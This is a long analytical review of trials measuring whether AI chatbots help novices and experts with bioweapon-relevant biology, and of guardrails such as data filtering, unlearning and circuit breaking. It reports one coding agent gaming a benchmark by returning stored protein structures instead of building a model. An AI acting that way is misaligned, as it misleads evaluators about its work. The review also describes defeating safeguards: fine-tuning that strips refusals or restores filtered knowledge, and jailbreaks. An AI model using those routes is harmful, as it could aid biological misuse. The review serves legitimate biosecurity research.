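The critics' second complaint is that refusing to repeat public text protects no one. They argue that some journal, textbook or forum has already explained whatever a chatbot refuses to explain about a virus, and that anyone serious enough to attempt a weapon would look it up. On this view, the refusal delays that person by an afternoon and denies students and doctors an answer they had good reason to want. Critics who make the strongest version of the argument concede that some of the material is hard to find, but say that most people are stopped from making a biological weapon by the laboratory work, which no text can do for them.

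Developers sometimes make the same argument. In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots told the New York Times that several widely available ones had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes Alex Sanderford of Anthropic, who saw "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. Anthropic and OpenAI still build guardrails because they worry more about extended help than about single answers.

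Defenders of guardrails reply that a chatbot finds the right source, combines it with others, explains it and corrects the user's mistakes. It may also provide information the user didn't ask for, whereas a search engine helps only with questions the user thinks to type. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it".

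But Relman is an expert who could tell a good answer from a bad one, and nobody recorded what he would have found in the same time with a search engine. Trials make that comparison by giving two groups the same task and internet access, and giving one group a chatbot as well. The groups should do about equally well if all that matters is that the information is public, but the chatbot group should do better if help with finding, combining, explaining and correcting also matters.

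### The first trials

Two trials from 2024 found little difference between people who had only the internet and people who also had a chatbot. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the gain in accuracy from GPT-4 as at most mild and not statistically significant.

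Both trials are outdated because they tested models from 2023. RAND's participants used public versions of the chatbots and ran into refusals, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer guardrails. A trial with guardrails on measures the help that still gets through. The dispute over public information is about how much help there is to block, which a trial can measure by turning the guardrails off.

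### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

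The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a chatbot without guardrails adds. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. The researchers registered their main measure before the work began.

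In a trial run by the research non-profit Active Site, four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site also published the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
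| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted everyone who had enrolled. The difference on the cell task came closest to significance, and people with chatbots succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

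People with chatbots also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because somebody who gets an early step right has a better chance at every later step of the same task. But it suggests that chatbots helped people to get started.

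### Why the laboratory result is uncertain

With only nine successes, luck could easily have decided which group did better. If two more people with chatbots had finished, their rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the other group's. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

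The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. At the low rates they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would have nearly doubled a novice's probability of success.

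The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in people's ability. They estimated that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would succeed with a chatbot, but the number could plausibly be from 7 to 26. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that chatbots help at least a little.

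Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, though other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. Taken together, the results are good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not help novices enormously, but poor evidence that they did not help at all. Most experts had expected the chatbots to help more than they did.

The estimate of 1.42 is for a single task, and small gains can compound. If each of three independent steps became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.9 times as likely to succeed. But the model's estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, probably because the chatbots helped with some tasks and not others. A real project would have more steps, including obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory, which the trial left out.

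The participants also differed from attackers in ways that could make the result overstate or understate how much a chatbot would help an attacker. They were paid students who could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined person could do both, and might then need the chatbot less or learn to use it better.

### Eight sets of questions on a screen

A trial of work done entirely at a computer found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used eight sets of difficult tasks, most of them about biology relevant to biosecurity. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film, worked through about 200 written questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with several chatbots. Another 47 people, with scientific and programming backgrounds, did longer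 coding and design tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, so they still got roughly five questions in six wrong. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5.1 per cent without chatbots and 27.7 per cent with them. Expert virologists working without chatbots had scored 22.2 per cent. The questions are hard partly because many of them require picking every correct statement from a list, and no others.

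The paper's summary says that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times "more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this. But 17 is only 3.4 times 5. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right instead of the chance of being right:

odds = chance of being right ÷ chance of being wrong

internet only: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

internet and chatbots: 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 0.205

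odds ratio: 0.205 ÷ 0.053 = 3.9

The remaining difference from 4.16 is probably due to rounding. When something raises the chance of success, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the chances, and the gap widens as success becomes more common. An improvement from 50 to 80 per cent makes people 1.6 times as accurate, but the odds ratio is 4. In the earlier formula, r would therefore be about 3.4, and only for a project that consisted of answering questions like these.

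The trial's written results also rest on ten people, some participants had tested language models before, and everyone knew when they were using a chatbot. These weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain why novices with chatbots did better on seven of the eight sets, often by a wide margin. Scale AI, the company that led the study, writes that years of study "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours". The scores don't support that claim, because answering a quarter of the questions on a virology test with a chatbot's help is not equivalent to having a virologist's training.

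The one exception was a long virology design task, in which the chatbot group scored 53 per cent and the group without chatbots scored 58 per cent. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this took away an advantage of having a chatbot, which would have helped participants find the paper. If so, chatbots help with a task like this largely by finding the right source, and they add little for someone who already has it. But only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left a required section out of its instructions.

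Participants most often said that the chatbot helped most by explaining concepts (35 per cent), followed by finding information (25 per cent). Only 12 per cent said it helped most by detecting errors. The researchers' analysis of the written answers suggests that corrections may have raised scores more than participants realised, though the estimate is very imprecise. Both results support the defenders' reply, since search engines are bad at explaining and correcting.

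### Whether guardrails got in the way

The participants used chatbots with at least some guardrails. The paper's summary says that 89.6 per cent of them "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information, which would damage the case for guardrails, but participants did not report this. The body of the paper says only that they gave "no indication of difficulty" in overcoming safeguards.

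The 89.6 per cent figure comes from a language model that read participants' written notes and labelled those that described a struggle with refusals or safety filters. It labelled 10.4 per cent, and the figure is the remainder. The questions participants answered after each task did not mention guardrails, though one asked about times when the chatbot had been unhelpful or frustrating. A person who met a refusal, switched to another chatbot and didn't write about it would count as having had no difficulty.

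The percentage's denominator is also unclear. According to the paper, the table covers 57 participants, but the chatbot group's percentages fit a total of 77 records, and this one corresponds to 8 of them. The analysis must therefore count some people more than once. A separate label, "LLM refusal", must either measure something other than chatbot refusals or measure them very badly, because it appears in 25 per cent of the records for people with chatbots and 22 per cent of those for people without, who had no chatbot to refuse them.

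A guardrail can only hinder requests that the chatbot is meant to refuse, and Zhang and colleagues don't count how many of their tasks would have led to such requests. Many of the questions concern ordinary laboratory technique, which a chatbot should normally explain. The virology design task was more sensitive. When the researchers gave it directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who was refused could have switched to one of the other models.

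The paper also doesn't say which models had classifiers running. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest protections, but the model became available only halfway through the study, and 11 per cent of participants used it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most popular model and handled a third of all messages. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the strongest guardrails of 2025 and none about those of 2026.

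Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. Their notes on refusals cannot support this, but their main result supports the narrower criticism that the guardrails let through a lot of useful help with biology. Novices did more than three times as well with guarded chatbots as without any chatbot. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the chatbots should have refused those questions, and a developer could reasonably argue that many of them should have been answered.

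### False answers instead of refusals

The same paper suggests that a plausible but wrong answer may deter people better than a refusal. A determined user easily recognises a refusal and looks for another route, but may trust a false answer and work in a useless direction. Zhang and colleagues present this as something they observed, but their trial did not compare people who received refusals with those who received false answers. The laboratory trial gives the idea some indirect support, because the chatbots' unintended mistakes seem to have held participants back.

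The main objection to giving false answers instead of refusing is that a guardrail cannot distinguish an attacker from a student who asks the same question. A virologist who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a false answer may ruin an experiment or hurt somebody. Once people knew that a developer's chatbot gave false answers, they would also have reason to distrust its accurate answers on the subject.

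Giving false answers might not work well against attackers either. In the paper's analysis, 83.1 per cent of the records for people with chatbots described an attempt to check what the chatbot had said. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other on a question about cells and went to outside sources to find out which was right. A false answer would mislead a user like that only if checking the other chatbots and the internet failed to reveal the error. Safe completions, which leave out dangerous detail without saying anything untrue, avoid most of these problems, though an attacker can tell that something is missing.

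### Why the laboratory and the screen gave different results

The usual explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge, such as the ability to recognise healthy cells at a glance. This would fit the laboratory finding that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette. If practical skill is the main barrier, critics can argue that guardrails withhold the kind of knowledge that matters least.

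The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle to keep cells alive because it requires sterile technique and visual judgement. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed it, and those with chatbots did better still. The chatbot group had no advantage in assembling DNA, which depends heavily on analysing sequences and choosing the right fragments and materials, work that people can do on paper.

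The chatbots were often wrong about these choices. People who used them first requested materials sooner than the other group, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have caught the errors, but a novice had little way to spot them until an experiment failed several days later.

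Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion from the transcripts of the trial. The SecureBio and RAND analysis found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, recommending the right DNA fragments where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The laboratory result is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because if novices failed partly due to bad advice, better models could help them more. A lack of practical skill alone would take much longer to overcome. But nobody has shown that novices can use the better advice.

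Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a defence. They say that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since many novices taught themselves to keep cells alive. But only 9 of 153 people completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory with harmless materials. Inexperience may therefore stop most people from completing all the steps, even if it is a poor barrier at any one of them.

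The two trials measured success differently, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. A question on a screen needs only one answer, so the score rises whenever the chatbot supplies a correct one. In the laboratory, a participant had to make a long series of correct decisions and carry out each by hand, so one bad piece of advice could undo the benefit of several good ones.

Users also have to know what to ask. On several of the computer-based tests, chatbots scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49 per cent, while novices with access to chatbots scored 25 per cent. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the people with chatbots never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have helped the chatbot identify the problem. Novices who learn to use chatbots better may therefore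 gain more from them. But people who used them more heavily in the laboratory were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task, so practice alone may not be enough.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with chatbots came to think that the chatbots were helping them less, while participants without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

### Experts and newer models

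Most of the remaining trials are small. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic-engineering task, half of them with an OpenAI model. Those with the model seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. Anthropic ran planning trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found notable uplift, which was one reason it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

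The evidence that chatbots help is stronger for people with training than for novices, at least on written tasks. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet on a task about reconstructing a virus. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic reported with its Mythos Preview model, experts with chatbots averaged 0.64 and those without averaged 0.37, a significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own products, but it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a model it was about to release.

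If experts really gain this much, it is hard to argue that chatbots merely repeat public information, because experts are best able to find and understand that information without help. Such gains would also be a problem for defenders, since experts are more likely than novices to get past a guardrail. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of how much chatbots help experts in a laboratory.

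One trial tested novices with 2026 models, but it can't show what a chatbot adds to the internet because no group worked with the internet alone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people used a new model called Beam to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but two people earned all of the Kimi K3 group's points. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. Even with an internet-only group, 20 people would have been too few to rule out uplift. The scores do suggest that neither model made the task easy for most novices.

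Comparing a new model with one already on the market tests whether releasing the new one would make matters worse. If an open-weight model already gives the same help, a guardrail on the new model adds little protection, but developers usually release a new model because it is better at something.

The internet is also a changing baseline. Both large trials had to keep the comparison group away from the AI-written summaries that search engines now show above their results. People searching at home see those summaries by default, so the trials' "internet alone" condition is becoming less like ordinary searching.

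No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost an estimated 1.9 million dollars, according to an essay by a researcher who worked on it, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four leading models came out during the trial. The researcher proposes a new trial about every six months and argues that developers should have guardrails ready before a trial shows they are needed, because good guardrails take months to build.

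## Experiments that remove hazardous knowledge from the model

A chatbot that refuses to explain something usually still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak can extract it. Trained refusal changes what the model writes, and a classifier changes what reaches the user, but neither removes the knowledge from the model. Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it. If the bakery trained its own chatbot and first deleted every text containing the carrot-cake recipe from the training data, a rival could not get the recipe by rewording the request.

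Removing hazardous knowledge matters most for open-weight models, which people can download. A company that hosts a chatbot on its own computers controls the classifiers around it, but someone who downloads a model can run it without them. They can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. The developer can't take back copies that people already have. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps, each a small update to the model. They tested whether filtering the training data would protect a model for longer.

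### How a filter sorts the training data

Several leading developers had already said that they filtered their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. O'Brien and colleagues published both. Their target was biology relevant to weapons, and they worked with a stand-in for it, advanced material that is related to such work but fairly harmless in itself. The filter has four steps:

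1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on the subject and draws up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data, and about 92 per cent pass in this way.
3. A classifier, which learned from about 198,000 labelled documents, scores how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
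4. The program discards documents that score above a threshold and keeps the others.

The keyword list comes first because searching for words takes almost no computing. This left the classifier so few documents to process that it used less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into training the model. The classifier was also a useful check on the list. In the final stage of training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents, the list flagged 9.4 per cent of them and the classifier cleared nearly half of those.

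A crude keyword filter does less harm on training data than on a live chatbot. A nurse whose question is blocked goes without an answer, but a model that loses a harmless article about nursing can learn the same things from many other articles. O'Brien and colleagues therefore preferred to remove too much. They trained two filtered models. For both, they used only a keyword list to filter the main body of training data, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents. They used the classifier for only one model, in the final stage of training. This mostly keyword-based filtering worked surprisingly well.

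### What the filtered models knew

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An otherwise identical model was trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which they never showed the model the options together and checked which answer it rated most likely. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

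The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier protections had. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

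That is too strong. The paper describes 300 million tokens as not very much, and an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about 50 dollars in computing. They treat a run of that size as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the point up to which the filter held. Either way, computing costs are not much of an obstacle.

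Getting the right text may be harder. The collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expertise to assemble something comparable on a truly dangerous subject. But they also say that nobody understands well how much effort this takes, and that it may take very little where the data are already public and well organised.

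### When the user supplies the missing information

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it if somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A chatbot that can search the web could find such an abstract by itself.

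O'Brien and colleagues reply that users can find anything a search tool can, so the chatbot probably adds little. This is the argument that the information is public anyway, and it has the same weakness here, because a filtered model could still explain a paper it had just retrieved. But the questions were easy for anyone who had the abstract, so the test doesn't show that a filtered model could combine a dozen papers into a working plan.

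A second technique, circuit breaking, partly closes this gap. It is extra training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of ordinary text alone. Models with circuit breaking answered badly even when given the abstract, and models with both protections resisted several other attacks better than models with only one. But no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

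A model's ability to use information supplied to it can be an advantage for a hosted chatbot. A developer could leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and connect the model to a library of sensitive material only for vetted users, which would be a form of trusted access. Maiwald and colleagues describe another way to provide such access, in which training confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model's parameters. The developer can then remove that part for the public and keep it for approved laboratories.

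O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by training the model on false information. They used Claude to rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and added the results to the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit cues in the test.

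Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge that is rare and precise. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need any particular fact to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can do little to stop a model from helping with a knife attack, because that takes only ordinary knowledge.

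### Finer filters and larger models

Anthropic tried filtering at about the same time. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of identifying text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on data with that text removed. Their best filter lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on tests of other subjects.

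The paper calls this a 33 per cent reduction. Guessing at random scores 25 per cent, so only the part above 25 counts as knowledge:

knowledge remaining = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filter therefore cut the model's margin over random guessing by a third, but that margin was less than nine points to begin with. The experiment is better evidence that filtering can be selective than that it makes a capable model safe. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the removed knowledge.

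Filters are also hard to judge in advance. When Chen and colleagues compared the methods on documents written by a language model, a large model prompted to detect weapons content did best. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filter. They think real documents may differ too much from the artificial ones. Adding a list of dangerous names to the best classifier brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same text.

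All these filters keep or drop whole documents, so if a long travel article about the bakery's village includes two lines of the recipe, the filter must either drop the article or leave the recipe in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead hid individual words and phrases and let the model learn from the surrounding text. They used medicine as the unwanted subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities.

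The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. Their performance in general science was unaffected, and their performance in biology fell slightly.

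The effect grew with model size. This is encouraging because a larger model could plausibly learn more from the few hazardous passages a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from related ones. But 1.8 billion parameters is very small for a language model in 2026, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the frontier.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model needs to know a subject in order to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen the hidden words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering and trained refusal can therefore work together, at least when the filter is fine-grained enough.

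### Erasing knowledge after training

A filter has to be in place before training starts, so a developer who later finds a gap in it would have to train the model again, which is very expensive for a leading model. Unlearning is the attempt to erase knowledge from a finished model. In one of the strongest methods, called RMU, the developer trains the model until its internal response to hazardous text resembles random noise, while keeping its response to other text the same. Another method, circuit breaking, is closely related to RMU.

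Unlearning can look better than filtering at first. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, models treated with RMU were much worse at medical text than filtered ones, but they regained the knowledge almost immediately once the researchers began to fine-tune them. At the largest model size, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing the filtering of individual words, and two-thirds as much as undoing document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering, but they used a bigger model and a different subject, and compared filtering with a different method, so how much longer a filter lasts is still uncertain.

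An unlearned model can recover its knowledge even if nobody is trying to restore it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more hazardous knowledge than before. This matters in practice because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation that Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023, which is that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Training meant to erase knowledge may therefore only hide it.

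Unlearning is therefore a poor guardrail for an open-weight model. It may still be useful on a hosted model, which users can message but can't retrain, and as an addition to filtering.

### Filtering models of proteins

On 26 October 2026, AISI published two studies of AI tools made for biologists. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and scientists use them to predict what a change to a protein will do. Some of the abilities that help design medicines could also help design dangerous viruses. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering has been the main guardrail.

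Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on all the available data and others on data that excluded viruses. They compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| | Gain from smallest to largest model, unfiltered | Gain, filtered |
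|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

As the models grew, the filtered ones improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones on ordinary proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. The filter's effect therefore grew with model size, as it did in language models. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models performed best on. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened the largest model's predictions of mutations.

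Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of rented computing. At the same rates, it would cost about $14 for a model with 650 million parameters and little more than $1 for one with 150 million, so a twentyfold increase in size raised the cost roughly fiftyfold. If another twentyfold increase did the same, the cost would be around $3,000, still far below the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the few models tested, each of which was trained only once.

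These prices don't include the cost of finding the data, which for proteins is mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing data on one group of viruses had little effect on what the models learned about others. A model apparently needs data on a particular family to become good at it. Controlling access to data that laboratories have not yet released could therefore do more than filtering. None of the tests measured whether anybody could cause harm with a restored model.

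Knowledge may also get past a filter indirectly. Scale AI, which helped develop a test of filtered biological models, says that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

Fine-tuning a biological model used to require a specialist, but coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, are changing that. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) describes an experiment on Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA whose developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, had Anthropic's Claude Code retrain the model on viral data. The agent never refused, and the work took a weekend and cost about $760.

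The retraining only partly succeeded. The model improved clearly on the sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on new ones was not statistically significant. Black, an expert, had earlier needed several weeks for similar work, though without some material that other researchers have since published. Righetti and colleagues judge the actual danger low, because other public models already outperform the retrained one. They conclude that a filter that relies on fine-tuning being difficult will weaken as agents make it easier.

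### Rebuilding a tool that nobody released

A developer can avoid the fine-tuning problem by not releasing the model and letting only approved users run it. The second AISI study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), examined whether this would be enough if the developer still published a paper about the tool. Four coding agents without internet access were asked to rebuild three biological tools. They received either the paper's abstract or the whole paper, along with suitable training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor. Each agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 in all.

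The table gives the rebuilt tools' average scores when the agent had the whole paper, as a percentage of the original's score on the same measure.

| Coding agent | Molecule designer (never released) | Protein sequence designer | Protein structure generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101% | 110% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91% | 100%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 92% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100% | 77% | 18% |
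| Average cost per attempt | $13 | $19 | $31 |

All four agents matched the molecule designer, whose developer has never published its code or parameters. None clearly reproduced the structure generator, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on it by returning known protein structures from a stored table instead of building a working model. The failures may be partly due to the time limit, since the original developers' code also scored zero after 12 hours.

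An agent could score above 100 per cent without improving on the original tool, because each score covered only one function and the agent could concentrate on that. The score for the molecule designer, for example, measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would be useful as a medicine or a poison. Some agents may also have reproduced published code from their training data. An automated check found clear signs of this in 7 of the 72 attempts and possible signs in another 17, mostly for the protein sequence designer.

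Publishing only the abstracts would not have hindered the agents much. Giving them the whole paper instead of the abstract raised the average score from 84.5 to 92.2 per cent for the sequence designer and made almost no difference for the molecule designer. The training data probably mattered more, but every agent received them, so the experiment did not test how agents would do without them. Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on controlling such data, in agreement with the protein study.

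The researchers wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but a guardrail led it to refuse the task. However, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the sequence designer, so a person whom Claude refused could have used Kimi K3 instead.

### Whether open-weight models make other guardrails pointless

Kimi K3's result illustrates a general objection to guardrails on hosted chatbots. Critics argue that a guardrail on a closed model is pointless because anybody it refuses can soon download an equally good model and strip out the refusals. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

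Defenders reply that the most capable model is the one worth guarding, since it offers help that people can't yet get elsewhere. The earlier formula for the share of successes a guardrail removes can show how much this reply is worth. It assumed that people whom the guardrail stops fall back on the internet alone. Suppose they fall back on an open-weight model, which multiplies their chance of success by a smaller factor than the closed one does:

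share of successes removed = b × (1 − r for the open model ÷ r for the closed model)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guardrail blocks 90 per cent of attempts to get help from the closed model (b = 0.9), and that success is five times as likely with the closed model as with the internet alone (r = 5) and three times as likely with an open model (r = 3). The guardrail then prevents 36 per cent of successes. It would prevent 72 per cent if people had only the internet to fall back on, and none if the open model were as good as the closed one. The critics are right that guardrails can't withhold help that open-weight models already give, but wrong about the additional help that only the closed model gives.

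The formula also assumes that everyone who is refused then turns to an open-weight model. Curious or impulsive people are much less likely to do so, even though websites that run open-weight models make it easier. The guardrail keeps most of its original effect on these people.

Against more patient people, the protection is mainly a delay. When a closed model can give a new kind of dangerous help, an open-weight model may match it four months later, and somebody planning a year-long project could wait for that. Four months also gives governments little time for the preparations that AISI hopes for. But as long as closed developers stay ahead, the newest kind of help will always be behind a guardrail for a while.

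Filtering could lengthen the delay in the subjects where it matters most. If a filter brought the open model's r down from 3 to 2, the closed model's guardrail would prevent 54 per cent of successes instead of 36, because the people it turned away would have a worse alternative. But every leading open-weight developer would have to filter, since an attacker needs only one capable model that still contains the knowledge. The filters would also have to withstand users who can spend 100 dollars on fine-tuning or have a coding agent do the work.

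## What the record of real use shows

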